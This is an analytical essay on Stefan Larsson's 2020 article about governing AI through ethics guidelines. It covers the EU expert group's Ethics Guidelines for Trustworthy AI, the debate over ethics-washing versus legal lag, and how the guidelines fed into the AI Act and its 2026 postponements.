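# Stefan Larsson's "On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines"

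## The article and the guidelines it examines

Ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI) are public, legally non-binding statements of principles for developing and using it. Companies, governments, universities and professional bodies issued dozens of them in the second half of the 2010s, when no major jurisdiction had a general law on AI. In *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* (2020), Stefan Larsson asks why governance took this form and how the guidelines fit with existing law. His main case is the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Ethics Guidelines), which an expert group wrote for the European Commission and published in April 2019.

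Larsson is a lawyer with doctorates in the sociology of law and in spatial planning. When the article came out, he was an associate professor of technology and social change at Lund University in Sweden, working on trust and transparency in digital markets.

The fifteen-page article presents no new data. Larsson compared policy documents, chiefly the Ethics Guidelines and the Commission's February 2020 White Paper on options for regulating AI, with existing European legislation and the research literature. He reports no interviews with members of the expert group and no study of a company using the guidelines. Reading the documents is enough to establish what they cover and where they overlap with the law, but not why so many organisations chose guidelines over something stronger. That depends on motives and timing, and he words his explanation as an interpretation.

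Larsson starts from the difference between soft law and binding law. Soft law consists of rules meant to guide conduct without legal force, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and voluntary commitments. Binding law, or hard law, consists of the statutes, regulations and court rulings that authorities can enforce. In *AI Ethics Guidelines*, a report for the Council of Europe, Ienca and Vayena (2020) define soft law as working by persuasion, and write that it can influence decisions in practice to a degree comparable to binding rules.

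Larsson asks socio-legal questions about AI ethics guidelines, which are a form of soft law. If a restaurant trade association advises its members to keep smokers away from their doorways, that advice is also soft law. A restaurant that ignores it may annoy its customers but can't be fined for doing so. A statute that bans smoking indoors and lets an inspector fine the owner is binding law. A lawyer reading the statute wants to know what counts as "indoors". A socio-legal researcher, who studies law as part of society, would also want to know whether people stopped smoking, who pushed for the association's advice, and whether that advice helped bring about the ban or helped the trade delay it.

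The article appeared in October 2020 in the *Asian Journal of Law and Society*, under the theme "Law and Artificial Intelligence in Asia", which probably explains why a text otherwise about Europe includes a short comparison with China and Japan. In 2017, China's State Council issued a plan that aimed for initial ethical norms and regulations on AI by 2020 and further codification by 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its principles in May 2019, with support from leading universities and the technology companies Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. In Japan, an expert group at the Cabinet Office published its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in March 2019. Larsson cites the legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka's observation that the Japanese principles are oriented towards policy, whereas the European guidelines start from individual rights. He develops the comparison little,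 although the Chinese plan set dates for a sequence much like the one he wants for Europe, with ethical norms first and codification afterwards.

One of Larsson's three conclusions is that law develops more slowly than technology. Machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, had advanced a long way in a few years. Legislation takes time because it needs reflection, research and a balancing of many interests. He thinks this delay, often called legal lag, is "very likely a significant contributor" to the prominence of ethics guidelines.

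Larsson concludes that governance has to move from principles to process. He argues that the guidelines share a core of values but, compared with law, contain little procedure for deciding who checks a system, how they check it, and what happens when it fails. He wants the values carried over into legislation, assessment methods and technical standards, and he expects national supervisory authorities to do much of this work. He thinks the ease of this shift depends on why the guidelines exist. If the guidelines are an early response to a fast-moving technology, procedure is the natural next stage, but companies that favoured them as a way of fending off binding law, which critics call ethics-washing, will resist it.

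Larsson's remaining conclusion is that computer scientists need to do research with people who study culture, norms, power and law, because a system that learns from records of human behaviour can reproduce and sometimes amplify the prejudices in those records. He wants that collaboration to extend to the definition of AI itself.

### The expert group and its text

In April 2018 the Commission adopted a strategy for AI that combined investment, preparation for social and economic change, and work on an ethical and legal framework. Two months later it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (the expert group), with 52 members chosen through an open call. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes and partly defends its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

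The members came from 28 countries, and 44% of them were women. They included academics in philosophy, law, computer science and engineering, as well as people from companies, consumer organisations, other non-governmental organisations and trade unions. Larsson mentions the companies Google, Bosch and Zalando, an online retailer, along with the digital rights group Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC. Critics, including one member, soon objected to industry's influence on the result.

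The Commission asked the group to write ethics guidelines for the people who develop and deploy AI, and policy and investment recommendations for governments and European institutions. It was therefore the Commission that decided the guidelines would be non-binding, as Smuha points out to those who blamed the group. The group had six months to produce a draft and three more to revise it. It published the draft on 18 December 2018, received more than 500 comments in an open consultation, and presented the final version on 8 April 2019.

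The group's rules of procedure called for consensus and allowed any member to write a dissenting opinion, but nobody wrote one. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems because, according to a notice on the first page, members do not necessarily agree with every statement in the document.

The group built the text around three components of "trustworthy AI", which should be lawful, ethical, and both technically and socially robust. Robustness matters because a system can do harm even when the people behind it mean well. The December draft had only two components, and the first combined fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles. Some commenters complained that this confused law with ethics, or even implied that ethics might replace law. A small legal task force reviewed the text, and the final version treats lawful and ethical as separate components.

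The group gave guidance on the ethical and robust components but not the lawful one, treating compliance with existing law as a precondition. Larsson finds this notable because the group's ethical requirements include privacy and non-discrimination, on which the European Union already had binding law. The group's reason for going beyond the law resembles his conclusion about speed. It wrote that laws "are not always up to speed with technological developments" and can also fall out of step with ethical norms or be badly suited to certain issues.

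The guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete over three chapters. The group began with four principles based on the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system can do and what it is for, and that those affected by a decision should, as far as possible, get an explanation of it.

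From the principles the group derived seven requirements. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), a web page presenting the document, and Smuha's summary together give their content:

1. Human agency and oversight: people should be able to make informed decisions, and a person should be in a position to take part in the system's decisions, monitor it or keep overall command of its use.
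2. Technical robustness and safety: the system should withstand attacks, work accurately and reliably, and have a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: besides protecting personal data, an organisation should look after the quality of its data and control who has access to it.
4. Transparency: it should be possible to trace how a system reached its result and to explain this in terms that suit the listener. People should know that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are.
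5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to people with disabilities and involve those whom the systems affect.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the effects to consider include those on democracy, the environment and future generations.
7. Accountability: outsiders or internal auditors should be able to examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm should have a route to redress.

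These demands are broad. For oversight, a company that buys software to rank job applicants would have to decide whether a recruiter looks at every ranking or only at a sample. For transparency, it would have to decide whether to tell applicants that software ranked them. For fairness, it would check whether the software marks women down because the company hired few women in the past.

The third chapter of the Ethics Guidelines is an assessment list, which turns each requirement into questions for organisations to answer. The group had hoped to test the list before publishing it but ran out of time, so testing took place afterwards, from June to December 2019. Larsson reports that more than 350 organisations took part. The group published the final version in July 2020.

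So the document contains more procedure than one would expect from Larsson's general complaint about ethics guidelines. This was deliberate, since Smuha writes that the group wanted to prevent adherence from turning into "an empty PR-exercise". After the consultation, its members also added a section on conflicts between principles, under which a system should not go ahead in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

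But a company that uses the assessment list answers the questions itself. The Ethics Guidelines give no authority the power to inspect the answers, and an organisation that skips the list breaks no rule. Larsson's point about process holds in this narrower form. The group supplied a method of checking, but nobody outside the organisation had the power to insist on it.

### How many guidelines there were, and what they agreed on

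For the scale of the wider trend, Larsson relied on a survey by three researchers at ETH Zurich, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the Ethics Guidelines. Of these, 88% came out after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies issued 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no African or South American country was represented except through international bodies.

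The researchers then coded the documents' content and identified eleven principles. Five appeared in more than half of the documents, though with little agreement on what each involved.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Where the documents differed |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | What to disclose: source code, use of data, a system's limitations, who is responsible |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Whether the point is to prevent bias, to respect diversity, or to let people appeal and obtain redress |
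| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Which harms count: discrimination, loss of privacy, bodily injury, loss of skills |
| Responsibility | 60 | Who answers for a system: developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry |
| Privacy | 47 | Whether to rely on technical solutions, more research or regulation |

Larsson describes this as "relative unanimity" on five principles, which somewhat overstates the agreement, since no principle appeared in all 84 documents and privacy appeared in only 56% of them. He does accurately report that the documents diverged on how to interpret the principles, why they matter, which issues and actors they concern, and how to put them into practice.

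Some of the differences between guidelines followed their writers' interests. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits to achieve transparency, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. Jobin and colleagues also found that some measures conflict with each other. Larger and more diverse datasets might reduce bias, for instance, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data.

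Larsson's argument depends more on the disagreement among the 84 documents than on their agreement. An authority cannot enforce "transparency" until somebody decides whether it means publishing source code or telling a loan applicant why the bank turned her down. Making that decision is most of the work of writing a rule, and the documents had not settled it.

The count available to Larsson was 84, and later counts are higher. Two of the same researchers, Ienca and Vayena, searched again in February 2020 and found 116 documents, even though they excluded those from intergovernmental bodies. The same five principles stood out, and again no principle was common to all the documents. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, reviewed 200 guidelines and recommendations, and *Governing AI in the World of Work* covers 245. These figures do not show how fast the number of guidelines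 grew, because the teams did not all apply the same rules about what to include.

The list of leading principles also depends on the categories researchers use. In *Consensus and Gaps in AI Ethics*, an analysis of 200 guidelines from 2014 to 2022, transparency again comes first, at 82.5%. Reliability, which was not one of the eleven principles in the 2019 survey, is second at 78%, ahead of fairness at 75.5%.

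## Ethics-washing and the slowness of law as explanations

Several critics held that companies promoted ethics guidelines to avoid legislation. Larsson accepts part of this, but thinks the guidelines also spread because AI developed faster than legislation.

Critics use the term ethics-washing for the use of ethical language or guidelines to look responsible and fend off binding law, with little change in conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. He describes a conference panel where a member of the ethics team at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind kept stressing how ethically the company behaved. By his account, she blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

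The definition of ethics-washing includes a purpose. A company is ethics-washing if it publishes a fairness principle to persuade a ministry to drop a bill, and then changes nothing. Another company may publish the same principle and mean it, but fail to apply it because its engineers don't know how. AI Myths, a website about misconceptions of AI, mentions 21 definitions of fairness in machine learning and notes that some exclude each other. The second company's failure isn't ethics-washing, although the two cases look much the same from outside.

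Guidelines may fall short for another reason, even if every company is sincere. Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), whose article Segerdahl summarises on a research ethics blog, accept that companies can use guidelines to avoid regulation. They think the bigger problem is treating ethics as a softer kind of legislation, because a fixed list of principles does little to help people notice what is new about a situation.

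Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for taking an ethical framework seriously, including early involvement of outsiders, independent oversight and a clear statement of what happens when ethical commitments conflict with the law. Hundreds of outsiders commented on the expert group's draft, but no independent body oversees how organisations use the final version. In a passage Smuha quotes, the group wrote that where law and ethics are in tension, "society should endeavour to align them". Readers can use Wagner's criteria to identify a weak framework, but not to determine why somebody wrote it.

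### The charge and its sources

Larsson cites critics who each make part of the ethics-washing charge. Taken together, their argument is that guidelines lack enforcement, that adopting them eases the pressure for law, and that industry helped write them, so they serve to delay binding law.

The point about enforcement comes from *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019), which compares 21 major guidelines. A company that breaks its principles may lose some reputation or its membership of a professional body, and Hagendorff considers both sanctions weak. Larsson reports this as a weakness of "the Ethics Guidelines", his label for the expert group's text, although Hagendorff was writing about AI ethics in general. The mismatch may just be due to loose capitalisation.

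The claim about pressure also comes from Hagendorff, who argues that when companies or research institutes write their own guidelines, they suggest to legislators that self-governance is enough, and so discourage binding law. His example is the Partnership on AI, whose members include Amazon, Facebook and Google. He writes that companies can point to their membership whenever somebody calls for regulation. This is plausible, but he does not name a bill that legislators dropped as a result. His argument also concerns guidelines that industry or science writes for itself, but he classes the expert group's text as a government document. Applying his argument to that text requires showing that industry heavily influenced it.

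Larsson says that Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology and member of the expert group, sees "similar risks". Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, warns that ethics may become a "fig leaf" for making technology acceptable. But he worries that the documents will lead to nothing in law or corporate conduct, which is different from saying that companies use them to delay law. He calls this a risk, and he credits the Commission's document with going further towards practice than any other he had read, though he adds that most companies seem to prefer minimal regulation.

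The evidence on industry's role comes mostly from inside the group. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, a report based on interviews with members, counted 23 company representatives among the 52 experts, or 26 with lobbying associations included. They counted four experts in ethics. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, told them that he and Urs Bergmann of Zalando had the task of defining "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops their list included:

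- research on autonomous weapons
- the scoring of citizens by the state
- automatic identification of people by their faces
- AI systems that conceal what they are

According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the whole document. By March 2019, his slides for a European Parliament seminar (Metzinger, 2019) stated that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The final text still discusses covert AI systems, the tracking of individuals and lethal autonomous weapons, but as critical concerns that developers have to consider rather than as red lines that would have required them to stop.

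Larsson summarises this episode accurately but leaves out Metzinger's verdict on the guidelines. Häggström (2019) quotes that verdict at length in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Metzinger, the main source for the charge of ethics-washing, wrote that industry "organizes and cultivates ethical debates to buy time". He also called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, yet the best text in the world on the subject.

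Industry members disputed his account. Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed the lobbying association DigitalEurope and sat on the group, called its work balanced in a *Wired* report that the Michael Dukakis Institute reposted. Not every deletion divided industry from the other members. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as machines that escape human control, was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave. However, *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* found that at least nine academic and civil-society members were at institutions with funding ties to large technology companies. These ties are a reason for caution, but they don't show what anyone argued in the meetings.

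The two remaining critics add less than their place in Larsson's article suggests. Yochai Benkler, a Harvard law professor, wrote a column for *Nature* that is reproduced in full in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *The Industry Shaping the Future of AI?*. Most of it concerns research funding, including a $7.6 million American programme on fairness in AI run with Amazon and Facebook's $7.5 million for an ethics centre in Munich. On the European group, Benkler cites an academic member who called the process industry-dominated "ethics washing". That description fits Metzinger, so Benkler and Metzinger are hardly independent sources. Veale (2020), in *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations*, examined a different document, the group's June 2019 advice to governments, as Larsson makes clear. Veale complained that it neglected power and infrastructure in the data economy, which could happen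 without anyone meaning to delay a law.

That leaves the conclusion that guidelines serve to put off binding law. Metzinger included this aim in his definition of ethics-washing. Times Higher Education reported that he told university leaders it is meant to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. The best evidence of an actual delay comes from Klöver and Fanta, who reported that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared the guidelines would not be ready in time. The pause benefited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the group still published its policy recommendations in June 2019, when the Commission had asked for them.

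### Smuha's defence

Smuha thinks the group's critics looked at one document and ignored its legal context. Many European laws already applied to AI, the Commission was speeding up its reviews of several of them, and nobody had announced a moratorium on new ones. The group wrote that its guidelines were not meant to replace regulation or to "deter the introduction thereof".

Her best evidence is the group's second document, the recommendations of June 2019. In it, the same 52 people asked European institutions to explore binding rules for the critical concerns, and to consider compulsory traceability, auditing and advance oversight for systems with a significant impact on people's lives. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) reports that they also recommended banning the scoring of citizens, one of the uses on Metzinger's list. A group that existed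 to prevent regulation would hardly have asked for these things. Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, still said the recommendations fell short of what was needed to enforce human rights.

Smuha's argument from procedure is weaker. She writes that because the group adopted its text by consensus, no set of stakeholders could impose its views on the others. A consensus rule protects members against unwanted additions, but Metzinger was complaining about deletions, and under the same rule a determined minority can keep a prohibition out. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but with half the members from industry, supporters of red lines could not have counted on winning one.

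Consumer and digital rights organisations in the group took a position between Metzinger's and Smuha's. Access Now, BEUC and the consumer standards body ANEC supported the guidelines on the day of publication but stressed that they could only be a first step. Molavi (2019), replying to Smuha's paper, also wanted enforceable law to come next.

### Larsson's second cause

Larsson agrees with the critics that companies "indubitably" have an incentive to avoid tougher rules by pointing to self-regulation and to internal policies that they barely implement. But he asks whether the rapid growth of AI was "just as important", because the field needed a softer approach until critical research could provide a stable foundation for regulation.

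Legislation is slow, in Larsson's view, because it requires research and the balancing of interests. Guidelines need less of both because nobody pays a fine if the wording turns out to be wrong. The expert group finished its guidelines in nine months, whereas the European Union did not adopt its binding law on AI until 2024. In the meantime, people who wanted some kind of rule wrote guidelines because they could produce them.

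Larsson cites Richard Abel's article *Law as Lag* (1982) on the inertia of law behind this legal lag, also known as the pacing problem. He concedes that lag "is more complex than it may seem", citing Lyria Bennett Moses's *Agents of Change* (2011), but does not explain why. Both references are in footnotes.

"Lag" covers several situations. There may be no rule for a new practice, such as a rule on whether a company must tell customers that they are talking to a machine. A rule may exist, but nobody knows how it applies. Discrimination law forbids employers to reject women because they are women, but it is less clear what a rejected applicant must prove when software ranked her low for reasons nobody can reconstruct. Or the rule may be clear, but the authority in charge lacks the staff or skill to inspect the software. A new statute is the obvious remedy only in the first situation. Courts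 can settle the second, and the third requires money and training. Larsson partly acknowledges this when he mentions the legal scholar Karl Renner's view that law can be dynamic and adaptive.

Larsson's explanation, that law is slow, is compatible with ethics-washing. A government may issue guidelines because it isn't ready to legislate, and a company may welcome them for that reason. How much each explanation accounts for probably also depends on who wrote the guidelines. Companies and government agencies wrote almost equal numbers of the 84 documents in the 2019 survey, and slow lawmaking is a more natural explanation for a ministry's guidelines than for a company's, since companies don't pass laws.

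The slowness of law explains some principles much better than others. Larsson reports that the White Paper found that existing legislation in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. But binding law already covered privacy and discrimination. Wagner raised this objection in 2018, when the Commission announced that it would base ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asked why it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. One answer is that engineers need a single practical document, and another is that the group writing the guidelines wanted to go beyond the legal minimum. Both are legitimate reasons to write guidelines, but neither concerns the slowness of law.

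A more awkward problem is that a company that wanted to regulate itself would also say that law is too slow. Larsson's wording makes this easy to miss. He sets out to explain why guidelines became prominent, but when he writes that the field "required" a softer approach, he comes closer to justifying them. If officials chose guidelines because they believed that law could not keep up, it matters whether companies persuaded them, because lobbying and the slowness of law would then be parts of the same explanation.

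### Evidence that would separate the two causes

Lobbying records would support the charge of ethics-washing if they showed companies citing their own principles in submissions opposing particular bills. Internal documents showing why a company adopted its principles would be even better evidence.

The timing of the guidelines doesn't clearly favor either explanation. AI Myths suggests that their rise from 2016 coincided with companies' fear of regulation, but says that the cause is hard to establish. Larsson's explanation predicts the same rise, because those years also brought rapid technical progress and public scandals.

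How companies respond to a bill should be more telling, and Larsson predicts that they will resist procedure if they meant the guidelines to be toothless. But supporting "regulation" in general wouldn't clear them of ethics-washing. AI Myths quotes the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, who distinguishes three options: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without much loss of profit, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans a technology. He argues that the industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third, and that talk of "ethical AI" helps it do so.

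The dispute over red lines fits Ochigame's pattern, since by Metzinger's account the industry members objected to the prohibitions but accepted seven broad requirements. So there is fair evidence that industry softened the expert group's text. There is much less evidence that industry caused the Commission to choose guidelines over law, because the Commission made that choice before the group existed.

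### Whether voluntary principles change conduct

Neither explanation settles whether guidelines work. Hagendorff answered "No, most often not", relying partly on an experiment with software developers. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers eleven short scenarios on topics such as collecting user data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Among both students and professionals, the answers of participants who saw the code first did not differ significantly on any scenario from the answers of those who did not.

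Hagendorff's conclusion that codes do not change professionals' behaviour goes beyond what the experiment showed. Participants said what they would do in imaginary situations after seeing a general code once. With 168 people, the study could also have missed a small effect. Murphy-Hill was more careful in an NC State release (2018), saying that the team was "unable to find any effect". The blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2022) notes that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. However, that sample was very small, and people who follow such news may differ in other ways.

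In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. The companies said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force, which is the bridging role that Larsson gives to guidelines. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024.

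| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest company (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest company (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and anyone who steals them can run it. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting them, but a zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence. A company with good but undisclosed security would score the same as one with none. Some of the companies did little or no model development, and Apple signed only in July 2024.

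Wang and colleagues measured how much companies could show they had done, so the high scores don't establish how much the commitments changed what companies did. The study had no comparison group of companies that hadn't signed, and its automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures. A company could therefore earn points for something it was already doing.

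A promise to publish something is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their most advanced models. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)*, eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. The other twelve kept a specific promise even though there was no legal penalty for breaking it, which is a better result than Hagendorff's verdict would suggest.

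Companies could keep that promise and still leave a great deal unspecified. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and gave them low scores. Much of the wording was so vague that the researchers struggled to predict what a company would do, or to determine afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. A company might write that way because it hasn't yet worked out the details or because it doesn't want to be held to them.

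## How ethics guidelines relate to binding law

European law already covered much of what the Ethics Guidelines recommend. Larsson names laws on data protection (including the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), discrimination, product liability, consumer protection and fundamental rights. He complains that ethics guidelines often overlap with such laws without explaining how the two should interact, and that the guidelines are strong on principles but weak on procedure.

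The expert group answered the first complaint by saying that organisations should obey the law and then go further. An organisation still has to find out where its legal duties stop, and the final assessment list of July 2020 gives limited help. Its privacy questions name measures such as an impact assessment and a data protection officer, and note that the GDPR makes some of them mandatory, but the organisation has to work out which. Lawyers writing in Inside Privacy's *EU High Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* also found it unclear from the guidelines whether the group supported specific new regulation.

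The overlap can also hide a conflict. A company that wants to know whether its software marks down applicants from ethnic minorities needs data on their ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. Under the Ethics Guidelines, the company should protect both privacy and fairness, and give reasons for any trade-off when principles conflict. But those reasons are no defence if the company has broken data protection law. Only legislators could resolve this, and they eventually did by allowing such processing under strict conditions. For example, a company may use the sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and must delete it after correcting the bias.

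### The White Paper's test for high risk

Larsson saw the Commission's White Paper of February 2020 as a step from principles towards law. Its main proposal was to reserve new duties for high-risk applications, defined by a two-part test. The application had to be in a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use also had to be risky. A hospital's appointment scheduler would pass the first part but normally fail the second.

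Larsson objects that the European Commission's test sorts every application into only two categories, and he points to the finer scale that the German Data Ethics Commission had proposed. The requirement that the sector be high-risk was probably a bigger problem. A supermarket chain isn't in a high-risk sector, yet software that rejects job applicants harms them as much there as in a hospital. The European Commission anticipated this and made recruitment high-risk in every sector, an exception Larsson doesn't mention. The eventual law was closer to this exception than to the test.

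According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans those at the top. High-risk systems are legal but subject to detailed duties. They include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as sorting CVs.

### Software that screens job applicants

Suppose a retailer buys software that ranks job applicants. The vendor trained it on past hiring decisions, and it has learned to mark people down for career gaps. More women than men have such gaps, so women end up lower in the ranking.

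European discrimination directives already forbid an employer to use an apparently neutral criterion that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The prohibition applies whether or not anybody intended the result, and whether a person or a program applied the criterion. The ethical principle of fairness adds little to it.

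A job applicant can struggle to prove discrimination because she has to present facts that suggest it before the burden of proof shifts to the employer. In 2012 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Galina Meister, whom a German software company had twice rejected without an interview, had no right to learn whether the company had hired somebody else, although a refusal to disclose anything could count against the company. Discrimination is harder still to prove for an applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her.

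Data protection law gives a little help to a job applicant who faces discrimination from an automated ranking. The GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. In 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning might apply to a ranking that a recruiter follows almost automatically, though the court hasn't settled that. Product liability law doesn't help her. A revised directive that expressly covers software applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, but it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for discrimination alone.

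The AI Act adds duties that apply before anybody complains. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, shows that the 2026 amendment left the main articles on high-risk systems largely unchanged. Article 6 exempts some minor tools, such as a program that performs only a narrow procedural task. But a system on the list of sensitive uses is always high-risk if it profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal characteristics is profiling.

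| | Ethics Guidelines | Discrimination law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Avoid unfair bias and look after data quality | Forbids the discriminatory result but prescribes no data check | The vendor must examine its data for bias and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce it |
| Records | Make results traceable | No specific duty, though an employer may need records to defend itself | The system must log events automatically; vendor and employer keep the logs they control for at least six months |
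| Human oversight | Keep a person able to take part, monitor or command | No specific duty | The vendor must make oversight possible; the employer must assign competent, trained people with authority |
| Assessment | Answer the assessment list, if willing | None before use | The vendor must assess the system before selling it |
| Sanction | None | Compensation or other penalties under national law | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller firms, whichever is lower) |

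Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the employer must also tell applicants that it is using the system. This settles one of the questions the Ethics Guidelines left to the company. It also eases the problem of proof, since applicants at least learn that there is a ranking to ask about.

Vendors of recruitment software carry out the assessment themselves, without an independent body. The law also requires some organisations to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. This duty falls mainly on public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain users in credit and insurance, so an ordinary retailer is exempt from it.

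So the AI Act relies on self-assessment here, as the expert group's list did. Legislators mostly added a right for authorities to see the answers. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years and, on a reasoned request, give it to an authority along with any logs it controls, and the authority can act on what it finds.

### What became of the Ethics Guidelines

Six of the group's seven requirements have some counterpart in the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Articles 10 to 15 cover data and its biases, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The exception is societal and environmental well-being, which is also the hardest of the seven to turn into a pass-or-fail test for vendors.

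The legislators acknowledged the influence of the Ethics Guidelines in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law but impose no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 7* calls for the common rules on high-risk systems to take the guidelines into account. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 27* describes all seven requirements, calls them non-binding, and recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and standards.

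Article 95 of the AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) puts that recommendation into practice. It requires the Commission's AI Office and the member states to facilitate voluntary codes for all AI systems, with clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. These codes may draw on the Ethics Guidelines. The guidelines therefore matter most for systems outside the high-risk category, such as film recommendation programs, for which the Act requires little.

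In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an article in the AI Act that would have required everyone covered by the law to make their best efforts to follow a set of general principles, taken largely from the Ethics Guidelines. Negotiators moved these principles to recital 27 in the final text. Larsson thought it conceivable that central parts of the guidelines would become law. Some did, but as specific duties for a limited class of systems, while the principles remained soft law for everything else.

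### Larsson's forecast and the AI Act

Larsson predicted that procedure would follow as a second stage if the guidelines reflected the speed of AI development, but that it would meet "considerable resistance" if industry had meant the guidelines to be toothless.

The second stage came slowly. Ursula von der Leyen had promised a legislative proposal within her first 100 days as Commission president. The Commission published the White Paper in that time, but the proposal did not come until April 2021, more than sixteen months after she took office. It had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, so legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Larsson had this kind of delay in mind when he wrote about legal lag.

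In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead, initially without sanctions. Companies including France's Mistral AI had lobbied for lighter rules. The proposal fits the charge of ethics washing better than anything in the expert group's history, because the governments were offering soft law in place of binding duties already under negotiation. The final law still included binding rules for these models.

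The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties on high-risk AI by 16 months for listed uses such as recruitment and by a year for AI in regulated products. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied.

| Rules | Original start | Position in early December 2026 |
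|---|---|---|
| First eight prohibitions | February 2025 | In force |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | August 2025 | In force |
| Transparency duties, such as disclosing that a user is talking to a machine | August 2026 | In force |
| Prohibition of systems that generate sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | Added in 2026 | In force since 2 December |
| High-risk duties for listed uses | August 2026 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
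| High-risk duties for AI in products | August 2027 | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council officially attribute the delay to late harmonised standards, missing guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities. Companies that follow these technical standards are presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, a vendor of recruitment software has to decide for itself when its data are "sufficiently representative".

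There is good evidence that these problems were real. Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying high-risk systems by 2 February 2026, but the Chartered Governance Institute reports that the Commission was still consulting on a draft in May. The standards bodies had missed their original deadline in 2025.

But in July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, had also publicly called for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause that month, but the Commission proposed one in November. This doesn't prove that the companies' request caused the change, since the standards were late anyway. The lateness isn't entirely independent of industry either, because company experts do much of the work on technical standards. I would need evidence that they slowed this work on purpose to count the lateness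 as resistance.

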